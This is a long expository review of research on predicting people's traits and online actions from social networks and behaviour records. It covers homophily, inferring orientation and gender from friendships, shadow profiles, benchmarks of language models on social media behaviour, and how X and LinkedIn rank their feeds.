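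The comparison favours strangers, however, because the pool of strangers is much larger. The dataset covered 266,278 users, and the best 20 matches from that many people will usually be closer than the best 20 from a small circle of contacts, even if the contacts are more similar on average. The study therefore supports searching the whole user base when ratings are available, but people may still have more in common with their contacts than with a random stranger.

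Lee and Brusilovsky also tried to identify the minority who resembled their contacts. The best predictor was whether the accounts a person followed followed one another, as they would in a close-knit group. The model for books that users had in common with their contacts had an AUC of 0.82, but it found only 14% of the minority at the threshold the researchers used.

### Why connected people are alike

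A person's behaviour may match that of their friends for three reasons. The first is homophily, which means that people who already share an interest, a job or a background are more likely to become friends. The second is influence, also called contagion, in which one friend takes up something because the other did. The third is that friends share circumstances, such as a neighbourhood or an employer, that affect them both.

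*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates homophily with two imaginary students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change their weight. A researcher who knew of the friendship but not the injuries might conclude that weight gain had spread from one to the other. A shared circumstance, such as a fast-food restaurant opening beside their hall of residence, would also make both students gain weight.

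The order in which two friends act does not show whether one influenced the other. Suppose they met at a running club, and one buys a running watch a month after the other. The later buyer may have copied the earlier one, or both may have wanted a watch all along. To rule out homophily, a researcher would have to measure every trait that helped bring the two together and also affects what they buy. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that, without strong assumptions, records of who knows whom and who did what cannot separate homophily, influence and the effect of people's own traits.

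Shalizi and Thomas show with simple examples that one-sided friendships cannot reliably separate influence from similarity. Some researchers had hoped they could, because if Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob does not name Ann, Bob should influence Ann more than she influences him, while similarity should work equally in both directions. But the same asymmetry can arise without any influence. Shalizi and Thomas also show that influence can be mistaken for the effect of shared traits. If people merely copy their friends, and friends tend to share a background, different groups can settle on different choices by chance. The choices would then seem to reflect the groups' characters, although no trait had made anyone prefer them.

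The telecommunications study shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Hill and colleagues paired each contact of a subscriber with someone who had no contact with a subscriber but was as similar as possible in the company's records. The contacts were still more likely to sign up. But pairing can only account for traits that the company recorded, and the contacts may have shared an unrecorded enthusiasm for technology with the subscribers.

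Hill and colleagues also found that subscribers' contacts who never received the mailing signed up at a rate of 0.11%, at least ten times the researchers' estimate for the general population. Word of mouth or shared tastes could explain this. Either could also explain why contacts mattered less for a new pricing plan on an older service. Subscribers' contacts never made up more than 3% of the people who joined that plan in a given month, while their share was higher, and mostly rising, for the new service. People may talk less about pricing plans than about new technology, or friends may have less in common when it comes to pricing.

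A classifier only needs data on how often people act when their contacts have acted, not on why they act. If 15% of people with a contact in the league join it, the prediction is 15% whether the contact persuaded them or they both already liked football. People rarely tell their friends which advertisements they have clicked on, so influence on those clicks was very unlikely, but contacts' clicks still helped predict a person's own.

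Why contacts behave alike matters to anyone who wants to change behaviour. Giving one person a product so that their friends will buy it works only if that person influences them. The cause also matters when circumstances change. If two colleagues eat at the same restaurant only because it is next to their office, one's behaviour will stop predicting the other's when either changes jobs.

### Traits inferred from friends

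One of the earliest tests of what friendships alone reveal was predicting sexual orientation. In *Gaydar* (2009), Jernigan and Mistree collected the Facebook profiles and friendships of MIT students. They fitted a logistic regression to 1,544 men who described themselves as straight, 21 as bisexual and 33 as gay, using the share of each man's friends who said they were gay. They then applied the model to 947 men who had not stated their orientation. The researchers personally knew ten of these men to be gay, and the model identified all ten.

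This small check measured recall but not precision, because nobody knew how many of the other men the program had labelled wrongly. Only about 2% of the labelled men described themselves as gay, so even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong labels. The result does show that the risk does not depend on what a person posts. Gayo-Avello (2010) inferred sensitive attributes in a similar way and warned, in *All liaisons are dangerous when all your friends are known to us*, that publishing a list of contacts is enough to put privacy at risk.

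Other attributes are easier to infer because people who share them form tight groups. Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010), in *You Are Who You Know*, studied Facebook users at Rice University and in New Orleans. They looked for densely connected communities and assumed that members of each community shared attributes. They could infer some attributes with high accuracy when only 20% of users had revealed theirs.

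The method cannot work for traits that friends do not share. *Measure of Node Similarity in Multilayer Networks* (2016) compared people linked by phone calls, text messages or physical proximity (measured with Bluetooth). Linked people were similar in demographic characteristics, behaviour and attitudes. They were no more alike than others in conscientiousness, agreeableness or neuroticism, were only slightly alike in extraversion, and tended to differ in openness. Kosinski and colleagues predicted openness better than any other trait from likes, so a person's likes may reveal traits that their choice of friends does not.

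Friends' friends can reveal a person's gender even when friends do not. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, analysed Facebook friendships at 97 American colleges in 2005. Students showed little preference for friends of their own gender. At Amherst College, where half the students were women, women made up 55% of women's friends, and men made up 51% of men's friends. Predicting that a person had the same gender as most of their friends therefore did little better than guessing.

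But some students had mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, whatever their own gender, and this variation was greater than chance would explain. Altenburger and Ugander call this monophily, meaning "love of one". If 80% of a student's friends are women, anyone on that student's friend list has about an 80% chance of being a woman. If a person appears on two such lists, and the lists are independent evidence, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. The prediction depends on the genders of the other people on the list, so the student who owns it can be of either gender.

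Across the colleges, methods that used friends' friends clearly outperformed methods that used only friends. To test the explanation, Altenburger and Ugander generated artificial networks in which people had no preference for their own gender on average, but individuals strongly preferred one gender or the other. In these networks, voting by friends had no predictive power, while methods that used friends' friends did well.

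The researchers ran their tests by hiding the gender of randomly chosen students who had disclosed it, which assumes that people who hide their gender are a random sample. But people who choose to hide their gender, political views or sexual orientation may differ from those who reveal them, so predictions about them could be less accurate.

### Finding a partner and predicting a break-up

The links among a person's friends can also show which friend is their partner. Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, studied 1.3 million Facebook users who were at least 20 years old, had 50 to 2,000 friends and had named a partner. They hid the partner's identity and tried to recover it from the friendships alone.

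Choosing the friend with the most mutual friends correctly identified the partner of only 24.7% of users, because that friend is often a colleague or classmate from a large, close-knit group. A partner tends to know people from several parts of a person's life. Backstrom and Kleinberg therefore measured dispersion, which counts the pairs of mutual friends who are not friends with each other and share no friend in the user's network other than the couple themselves.

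For example, suppose a user shares 20 mutual friends with a colleague, and all 20 know one another, so the dispersion is zero. The user shares only ten with their partner: four colleagues, three relatives and three old school friends. Each of the ten knows everyone in their own group and nobody in the other two. The number of unconnected pairs is 4 × 3 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 33. Dividing by the number of mutual friends gives 3.3 for the partner and 0 for the colleague.

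This ratio alone identified the partner of 48.0% of users, and a refined version identified the partner of 50.6%. Random guessing would be right at most 2% of the time. The refined version worked for 60.7% of married users but only 34.4% of those "in a relationship". For newer relationships, a better clue was whose profile the user had looked at most often. A model that combined 48 measures of network structure with 72 measures of interaction, such as messages and shared photos, identified the partner of 70.5% of users.

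Network structure was much worse at predicting whether a person had a partner at all. Predictions based on it separated single people from those in any kind of relationship with 61.6% accuracy, against 59.8% for always guessing "in a relationship". Age, gender, country and time on Facebook gave 67.9%, and adding the network raised this only to 68.3%. Single people also have friends, such as siblings, who know people from several parts of their lives. The method's success at identifying partners therefore depends on knowing in advance that a person has one.

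Dispersion also helped predict break-ups. Backstrom and Kleinberg measured how often people changed their status from "in a relationship" to "single" within 60 days. The rate fell steadily as dispersion rose. For relationships up to a year old, it was roughly 50% higher when the method failed to identify the partner than when it succeeded.

Unlike most trait inference, this predicted a later event, but it is a weak basis for judging any one couple. If, for example, 10% of the couples the method recognised broke up within two months, about 15% of the others would too, so most of those would still be together. Breakups were also identified from changes in Facebook relationship status, which people may make late or not at all.

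### People who never joined

When members upload their email or phone contacts, a platform learns the names, addresses or numbers of people who have no account, and who knows them. A shadow profile is a set of inferences about such a person, based on data that others have shared.

Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, showed that a platform could predict whether two non-members known to the same member also knew each other. They used the friendships among members and members' email contacts outside the platform. The AUC was at least 0.85, even with cautious assumptions about how many people were members and how many members shared their contacts.

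*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) tested whether a social network could infer the sexual orientation of people who had never joined. Platforms do not publish this information about real non-members, so the researchers took data from more than 3 million accounts and treated some users as non-members to be able to check the predictions. They deleted everything these users had said about themselves and kept only the links that a random fraction of the remaining members would have revealed by sharing their contact lists. A random forest then predicted the supposed non-members' sexual orientation from their contacts. Predictions improved as more people joined and as more of them shared information.

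Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, made the test more realistic by using the history of Friendster, a defunct social network. He used data from people who had joined at earlier stages of its growth to predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of those who had not. The network's size and its members' willingness to share contacts had a multiplicative effect on predictive performance, so an increase in either made the other a greater privacy risk to people who had not joined.

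Growth in membership and in contact sharing could reinforce each other in exposing the social ties of people who never joined. Suppose a non-member has 100 acquaintances, 20% of whom have joined, and 30% of members share their contact lists. The platform can then link the person to 100 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 members. Doubling either membership or sharing raises this to 12, and doubling both raises it to 24.

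Garcia, Goel and colleagues later tested the idea on location in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*. They predicted where Twitter users lived using only data from friends who had joined earlier, which Twitter could have had before those users joined. The friends' data helped to predict location. Predictions were better for people with more friends already on Twitter and when Twitter users were more inclined to share their phone contacts.

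Platforms have a commercial reason to make such inferences about new members. Goel and Goldstein point out that these members often import their email contacts, so a company can choose advertisements for them based on their friends' behaviour before it has any record of what they do themselves. A platform could have the same information about people before they join. According to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, Garcia cautions that his study shows only that platforms could build profiles of outsiders, not that they do.

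In the Friendster and Twitter studies, researchers could check their predictions only because everyone they treated as an outsider eventually opened an account. They also had to reconstruct people's earlier contacts from the friendships they formed on the platform after joining. Someone who never joins may have fewer friends there, or friends who are less like them, and an address book contains plumbers, landlords and former colleagues as well as friends. Accuracy for people who never join could therefore be lower than these studies suggest.

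## Tests on withheld actions: purpose-built classifiers and language models

Researchers can test a prediction program by hiding something a person did, such as liking a post, and having the program predict it from the rest of the record. The best programs beat chance on such tests, usually by a modest margin, and models trained on records of behaviour often do better than larger general-purpose ones. But nearly all the tests leave out the most common outcome, doing nothing, and some give the program information that exists only after the event. Both problems make the scores higher than the programs would get on a live feed.

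### The winning system in the Bluesky contest

White and Shimorina won the 2025 SocialSim challenge, which supplied 6.4 million conversations for training, many of them about that year's Canadian federal election. Teams knew which of 25 clusters the user belonged to. They had to choose among the 12 actions and, if the action was a reply, write its text. The winning system tries four methods in turn.

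The system first predicts a reply for any conversation with three or more messages, because every training conversation that long ended in a reply. This pattern probably comes from how the organisers assembled the data, since people can also like a post deep in a conversation.

For shorter conversations, the system looks up the exact text of the post in a table of other people's responses to it. If at least ten members of the user's cluster responded, and at least 85% of them did the same thing, the system predicts that action. When the cluster has too few responses, the system counts those of all users and requires 90% agreement. For rare actions the threshold is only 70%, because none of the trained models exceeded 70% accuracy on those. White and Shimorina put the accuracy of this method at 85 to 90%, the same figures as the main thresholds. The method answers only when people have largely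 agreed, so it handles the easiest cases.

Boosted trees, with a separate model for each cluster, classify the cases without a clear vote. White and Shimorina merged the ten rare actions into one class, "other", so the trees chose between "follow", "like" and "other". They also gave more weight to the rarer classes in training. The features were counts of keywords on 11 main topics, simple measures of the text such as its length and number of question marks, and the times of the post and the response.

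The trees' macro F1 averaged 0.64 across the clusters, ranging from 0.52 to 0.75. Always guessing a cluster's most common class would score 0.28. Two versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 0.48 after fine-tuning. This comparison favours the trees, because the RoBERTa models were trained on only 100,000 conversations, less than 2% of the data, and apparently used only the text. Larger language models given a few examples in the prompt did worse than RoBERTa.

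If the trees classify an action as "other", a neural network predicts which of the ten rare actions it was. One branch turns the text into 768 numbers using a model trained on 154 million tweets, another processes 12 features based on time, and the network classifies the combined results. Its macro F1 was 0.56, but it scored zero on cancelling a repost, unblocking someone and deleting a post, which had 2, 3 and 14 training examples respectively. The other seven actions must therefore have averaged 0.80.

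The 0.56 applies to cases already known to involve a rare action. In the full system, the trees have to find those cases first, and their average F1 for "other" was only 0.30. In one cluster with very few rare actions, their F1 was zero.

| Method | Share of conversations it decided | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a reply if there are three or more messages | 1.0% | None given |
| Vote of users who responded to the same post | 22.1% | 85–90% accuracy |
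| Boosted trees, when they chose "follow" or "like" | 70.5% | Macro F1 0.64 on three classes |
| Neural network for rare actions | 6.5% | Macro F1 0.56 on ten classes |

When the predicted action was a reply, the language model GPT-4.1-mini wrote the text. White and Shimorina tested this on 1,000 conversations that had ended in a real reply, measuring the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated and real replies. The average was 0.83, but even the lowest score was 0.70, so the scores leave little room to tell good imitations from bad ones.

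### Why these scores flatter the system

Much of the system's accuracy came from time data, including the time of the response itself. In the tree model for one cluster, the response time had an importance score of 1,049 and the time of the original post 793, while the highest-ranked topic, Canadian politics, had 268. In the rare-action network, adding times raised macro F1 from 0.42 to 0.56 and weighted F1, an average in which common classes count for more, from 0.41 to 0.87. A platform ranking a feed could fairly use the current time and the age of each post, but it does not know when, or whether, the user will respond.

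White and Shimorina give one reason the times help: someone who responds within 30 seconds probably already follows the author, because otherwise the post would not have reached them so soon. A person cannot follow the same account twice, so the response is likely to be a like. A platform could fairly use its own list of who follows whom to check whether the person follows the author, but the contest data did not include that list.

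Long delays are probably informative because of how the dataset was built, rather than how people behave. People follow accounts, not posts, so *BluePrint* attaches each follow to the latest post by that account. In one example from the contest data, a user "responds" to a post by following its author 47 days later. Few people like posts that old, so a long delay probably points to a follow. Attaching follows to posts also affects the vote. If an account posts once and then gains 200 followers, the post collects 200 "follow" votes, even if none of the followers read it.

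Even the unit of time is uncertain. White and Shimorina read the values as seconds, but *BluePrint*, which came out after the contest, describes replacing each timestamp with the message's position in chronological order. If the contest used positions, the figure of 47 days is a count of the messages in between, and the features for time of day and day of the week are meaningless.

The vote and the clusters may also include information that was not available before the user responded. White and Shimorina describe no time limit on the votes, so a prediction can draw on people who responded to the post after the user did. The organisers formed the clusters from everything each user had written, possibly including the reply that the system had to predict. Any advantage from including that reply is probably small, because there are only 25 clusters.

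A more important limit is that the contest leaves out the option of doing nothing. Suppose someone sees 1,000 posts in a week, likes 20, follows the accounts behind another five and scrolls past the other 975. A system that has to name an action for every post would be right at most 25 times, or 2.5%. A program that always predicted "nothing" would be right 97.5% of the time, although it would be useless for ranking a feed. The contest scores measure only how well the system distinguishes a like from a follow once someone has acted.

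White and Shimorina write that all their results come from conversations set aside for development, but later describe the 0.64 as performance on the training data. If the later statement is right, the figure is also inflated because the models were trained on the answers. They report similar results on the contest's private test set and the development data.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would split the data by date. For example, the program would learn from everything up to the end of June and then predict what people did in July. Every input, including votes, clusters and profiles, would have to come from before the action being predicted.

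For language models, the test period should also start after the model's training data end, because the model may have memorised earlier posts. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, which tested whether models could tell a user's newer posts from other people's. GPT-4 reached a weighted F1 of 0.85 on tweets from January 2024 onwards, after the models' training data end, about the same as on older tweets.

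The test also needs posts that the person saw and ignored. Outside researchers have no log of these, so they usually add posts that the person did not interact with. The score depends heavily on which posts they add. For example, a football fan's likes are much easier to tell from random posts about knitting than from other posts about the same match. In Davoudi and colleagues' experiment, changing how they chose the other people's posts moved accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, while changing how they chose the users moved it by 6.

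Finally, a fair test compares the model with guesses based on each person's own habits. Suppose 60% of users mostly like posts and 40% mostly repost them, and everyone sticks to their usual action nine times out of ten. Guessing each person's usual action would be right 90% of the time, while always guessing "like" would be right 58% of the time. A model with 85% accuracy would beat the second method but not the first. Goel and Goldstein used a habit-based baseline for the fantasy football league, and their best model beat it by only 8 points.

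The contest data do not allow this comparison. To protect privacy, *BluePrint* gives each user a different pseudonym in every conversation, so nobody can link one person's actions across conversations. A system can at best predict what a typical member of a cluster would do.

### Language models with access to a person's record

Several tests since 2025 give a language model the record of one identified user. *SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests models as agents that can call software tools, in this case to search for a user's profile and past posts. One of its eight tasks is to predict whether a given user will like, repost or comment on a given post, using data largely from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X.

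Xue and colleagues asked 3,000 such questions, 1,000 for each action. They matched each real interaction with a randomly chosen post that the same user had not interacted with in that way, so half the correct answers were "no" and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best of the 13 models, Qwen3-32B, scored 67.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.5% and GPT-4o 55.2%.

Five models scored below 50%, probably because they left between 11% and 32% of the tasks unfinished, and an unfinished task appears to count as a wrong answer. If so, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 34.2% but completed only 67.6% of its tasks, was right on about 51% of those it completed. The same calculation gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Qwen3-32B. A version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to reason from the larger model DeepSeek-R1 scored 43.5%, against 61.7% for the original, and did worse even on the tasks it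 completed.

A model that scores 67% could still be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a real feed. If a user interacts with 2% of the posts they see, and the model is equally accurate on the posts they interact with and the posts they don't, only about 4% of the flagged posts would lead to an interaction, twice the 2% base rate.

The test may also be easier than it looks. A random post is often one the user never saw, or one on a subject they never discuss. The description of the search tool gives no cut-off date, so a model may have read posts the user published after the interaction. Xue and colleagues used harder alternatives in a task where the model had to say whether a user had written a particular comment. The false examples were comments by other people under the same post. No model scored above 58.3%, where chance was again 50%.

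*PsyMemBehav*, from October 2026, meets more of the conditions for a fair test. Its dataset covers 5.57 million actions by 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, an average of about 950 each. The researchers trained the models on 5,000 users and kept the other 862 for validation and testing. For each person in the test, the models received a profile of 41 traits and habits, which a language model had inferred from the person's earlier history, and the five past actions whose wording was closest to the current conversation. All of this information came from before the action to be predicted.

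A model had to identify which post or comment the user had responded to, and then whether the response was a comment, a like or a repost.

| Model | Right post or comment | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| PsyMemBehav 27B | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.5% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, from which PsyMemBehav 27B started | 47.9% | 56.6% |

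All the models received the same profiles and past actions, so the 15-point gap in the last column between PsyMemBehav and its starting point comes from training. In the first stage, a "teacher" model received the action a user had taken and wrote a plausible explanation for it. PsyMemBehav then learned to produce both the explanation and the action from the user's record alone. In the second stage, it learned from pairs of complete answers, one of which a judge had rated higher on ten criteria, with choosing the right action counting double.

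Tests on a smaller version with 9 billion parameters show which parts of the method mattered. Before training, the model chose the right action 51.6% of the time. Telling it to reason step by step lowered this to 47.3%, and training it on the actions alone lowered it to 49.2%. Training it with the teacher's explanations raised accuracy to 53.6%, and the second stage raised it to 59.5%. The explanations need not be true to improve accuracy. The teacher already knew the answer when it wrote them, and *PsyMemBehav* does not treat them as an account of what users thought.

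The 71.4% is higher than the third that random guessing among three actions would get right, but the table of results compares only language models and leaves out the baseline of guessing each user's usual action. That baseline could be high, because some people almost never do anything but comment. The dataset also favours active accounts with long histories, and the user acted in every test case, so the result doesn't measure how well the models predict whether someone will act at all.

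The effect of that last restriction shows up when models simulate whole discussions. In real comment threads, most replies went unanswered, and in 4% of the pairs of people who interacted, each had replied to the other. The figure was 12% in threads continued by PsyMemBehav, 18% with GPT-5.4, and 44% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Learning from what users did next

In *Vela*, also published in October 2026, Xiao, Sun and colleagues trained a language model on the records of 100,000 users of a large social media platform, covering periods from several weeks to several years. The records included what people viewed, searched for, bought, posted, followed and hid. The researchers cut each record into segments, showed the model roughly the first two-thirds of each segment and asked about the hidden remainder, such as which of several products the person would go on to buy.

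They trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on about 75,000 sets of questions with answers. Its score on a test of 982 similar sets about other users rose from 51.5 to 63.0, close to the 64.0 scored by Kimi-K3, a model 80 times its size.

Only 50 of the 91 question templates ask about future behaviour, so this score does not measure forecasting accuracy. The other 41 ask the model to summarise a person's interests or explain something the person did. Another language model, Qwen3.8, grades the answers.

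Qwen3.8 also wrote the answers that the new model learned to imitate, so part of the gain probably comes from learning to answer the way the grader does. Results on four outside tests based on real users fit that explanation. The score rose by 10.1 and 11.2 points on the two tests that Qwen3.8 graded, but by only 0.2 and 3.2 on the two with fixed scoring rules. Training on 4,700 sets of answers by Qwen3.8 raised the score on the main test to 59.2, whereas training on 9,375 sets of the new model's own best answers raised it only to 53.5. The training also improved the model's score on a graduate-level science test by 4.6 points, which is easier to explain by learning from a stronger model than by learning about shoppers.

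In the outside test closest to a plain forecast, a model receives a user's history and a list of products, and ranks the products by how likely the user is to buy them. The score is the share of actual purchases that appear in the model's top 20.

| Model | Parameters | Purchases among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 31 billion | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 43.8% |
| The same model after training on user records | 35 billion | 44.0% |
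| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 45.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 44.9% |

The largest model has about 90 times as many parameters as the smallest, but their results differ by half a percentage point. Training on the outcomes of 75,000 segments of behaviour made no real difference either. The most likely explanation is that the histories contain limited information about which product a person will buy, and all the models already extract most of it. Alternatively, all of them may fail to detect the same clues, which a classifier built for purchases might find.

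The test has the same weakness as *SoMe* in its choice of wrong options. In the questions that offer a list, the wrong options are items that other users acted on. The platform's records of views could have supplied items that the person viewed but did not act on, which would have made the test harder and more realistic.

### Which kinds of record help

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compares predictions based on who people are with predictions based on what they have done. The researchers turned votes from Debate.org, where users pick one side of a question, into 119,118 statements of agreement or disagreement by 5,775 users. Language models then predicted the newest 20% of each user's statements. The models received nothing about the user, a profile, the oldest 80% of the user's statements, or both. To prevent leakage, the researchers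 removed any earlier statement that was nearly identical to one in the test.

| What the model received | Average macro F1 of nine models | Best model (Phi-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| Profile | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Earlier statements | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.5% |

Without information about the user, the models did little better than guessing, which is right about 50% of the time on a yes/no question. Either a profile or a list of earlier votes added about six points, and using both added little more. The nine models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably gain more from the same records.

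Results varied by topic, which the averages don't show. For politics and religion, the profile helped a lot and earlier votes added little. For sport, entertainment, cars and travel, earlier votes helped more. Malone and colleagues conclude that opinions on politics and religion depend more closely on social identity, while tastes in cars or sport are personal.

That may be true, but their "demographic" profiles contained more than demographic facts. The example they print lists a user's age, sex, education, income and relationship status, and also that he is a libertarian and an agnostic. Knowing that he is an agnostic gives a model most of what it needs to predict his vote on whether God exists. The study therefore shows that a stated ideology is about as useful for prediction as a list of past votes, but it gives little evidence that age, sex or income are.

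*PsyMemBehav* makes a similar comparison for actions. Its profiles contain 22 general traits, such as the Big Five and moral values, and 19 habits of online behaviour, such as how often a person posts or replies. The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on actions fell from 53.6% to 52.5% without the general traits and to 52.4% without the online habits. Both groups helped more with choosing the right post or comment, where the traits added 2.9 points and the habits 4.3.

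Longer histories did not always help either. *PsyMemBehav* varied how many past actions a model received and found that the quality of its predicted comments was best with five. Additional actions brought in repetition and irrelevant material. Even in a very long record, only a small part may bear on the person's next action, so selecting that part is a major part of the problem.

### A model trained on surveys and experiments

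Ye, Huo and colleagues published their model, Chiron, in November 2026 (*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*). It learned mainly from questionnaires, with some personal writing and the published results of social science experiments. It also started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Chiron trains on three tasks at once. One is to answer questions as a particular person would, given some of that person's other answers or writing. Another is to estimate 109 psychological traits. The model condenses a person's record into a list of numbers, h, and calculates each trait as

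score = a × cos(h − μ, v) + b

where h is scaled to length 1, μ is the average of such lists over many people, and v is a direction that the model has learned for the trait. Subtracting the average leaves what is unusual about the person. The constants a and b convert the result to the scale of the trait. The remaining task is to produce a realistic spread of answers for the participants in an experiment.

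Ye and colleagues tested the predictions about individuals by withholding answers in 29 areas, including personality questionnaires, the World Values Survey and labels on tweets. Chiron was right 50.4% of the time on average, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the model that Chiron started from scored between 38.2% and 41.8%. These are the newest general-purpose models in any of the tests described here, and a much smaller model with the right training clearly outperformed them.

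Most of Chiron's lead depends on familiar questions. In the 25 areas it was trained on, it scored 52.2% on new people, almost ten points ahead of the best rival. On the four questionnaires it had not been trained to predict, it scored 39.1% against 37.0%. It still ranked first on all four, but a two-point lead does not show a general ability to predict people.

Ye and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are weak because training them to give helpful and acceptable answers makes them treat people as more alike than they are. When the three newest models estimated people's Big Five personality traits from their Reddit posts, the estimates varied only about 40% as much as the people's own questionnaire scores. Chiron's estimates varied 57% as much, and its starting model's varied 52% as much.

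The same flattening distorts simulated experiments. Researchers often report an experiment's effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If the simulated participants answer too similarly, the spread shrinks and d becomes too large. On 25 effects from experiments that Chiron had not trained on, the three newest models were off by between 1.25 and 3.90 on average, and Chiron was off by 0.22. A d of 0.8 counts as a large effect in this field.

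This makes Chiron useful for planning experiments, but its 50.4% is weak evidence of how well it would predict behaviour on a platform. The withheld items are mostly answers from the same questionnaire as the visible ones, so both reflect the same mood and the same way of using the scale. Some questions about writing test trait inference, such as which mental-health condition a Twitter user has. For blogs, the researchers used a language model to extract statements about each author's habits and withheld a quarter of them, regardless of the order in which the author wrote them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Chiron treats a record as a snapshot, and want to add dates so that it can tell lasting traits from passing moods.

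## What deployed feed-ranking systems show

Platforms can test their predictions by changing the feed for some users and seeing what happens. X and LinkedIn have both described their 2026 feed-ranking systems in detail. LinkedIn reports that a better ranker made people stay about 2% longer and react about 4% more often. Neither company has published how often its predictions are right, and part of any such system's accuracy comes from influencing the behaviour it predicts.

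### How X ranks the "For You" feed

X released code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 and added to it in May and August. According to X's May documentation (X, 2026), the system builds the feed in stages when a user opens it.

The system first collects candidate posts from two main sources. One is a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. The other is a similarity search over posts from the whole platform, which returns those whose embeddings best match an embedding of the user's features and past engagement. The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by accounts the user has blocked or muted.

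Next, a transformer takes the user's engagement history and a candidate post, and outputs a probability for each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting. The transformer compares each post with the user's history but not with the other candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are being ranked. By August the model had about sixty outputs, according to JOPR's blog post on the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Some of these are quantities, such as the number of seconds the user will spend on the post.

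Finally, the system combines the predictions into one score:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

X published the weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them for the main actions. The table applies five of them to two posts with invented probabilities for one user:

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
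|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.004% | −0.009 |
| Total | | | 0.070 | | 0.126 |

Post B ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it and more likely to report it. No action on either post has a probability above 5%.

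The weights multiply the probability that this viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted. After the release, some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a correcting note to the code the next day. The weight for reports is large because the predicted probability of a report is, on average, less than a thousandth of that of a like. The report term therefore subtracts, on average, less than half of what the like term adds.

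After computing the sum, the system makes several adjustments. JOPR reports that an author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, with a minimum of 25% for later posts. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around 15th place. When two people follow each other, the weight for a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20.

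The order of the feed therefore reflects X's choices as well as its predictions. In 2023, Twitter, as X was then called, gave a reply a weight of 13.5, which was 27 times that of a like. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the August release but kept the additive formula. Changing the weights can change the feed even when the predictions stay the same, and the Knight First Amendment Institute observed after the 2023 release that platforms change such weights often.

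### What X has not published

The January release contained no numerical weights, training data or trained model, according to PPC Land (2026). X described the code as representative of its internal model except for some changes needed to run it at scale. In May, X added a small trained model with two transformer layers. In August, it added the weights in the scoring formula, the code that trains and runs the production model, and synthetic data for experiments. It has still not released the production model's parameters or the user records the model learned from. Outsiders can see how X turns probabilities into a ranking, but they can't measure how accurate the probabilities are.

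In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of X's older code, as updated in 2025. They found 13 points where the working system depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. They also note that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes, which is equally true of the 2026 release.

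### LinkedIn's ranker

LinkedIn's engineers have published results from tests on users. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes Feed SR, a transformer that replaced an older neural network and now ranks most of the feed on LinkedIn, which has 1.2 billion members.

The model receives a sequence of up to 1,000 past posts from a member's feed, each followed by what the member did. Unlike the benchmarks, this record includes posts that the member ignored. LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of the posts that a member did not click, so the sequence reaches further back. If someone clicks on 5% of posts, the record keeps about 145 of every 1,000 posts they see (50 clicked and about 95 unclicked), so a full sequence covers about 6,900 posts. The model learns to predict the member's actions at each point in the sequence,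 including long looks, likes, comments and shares. LinkedIn then combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as X does.

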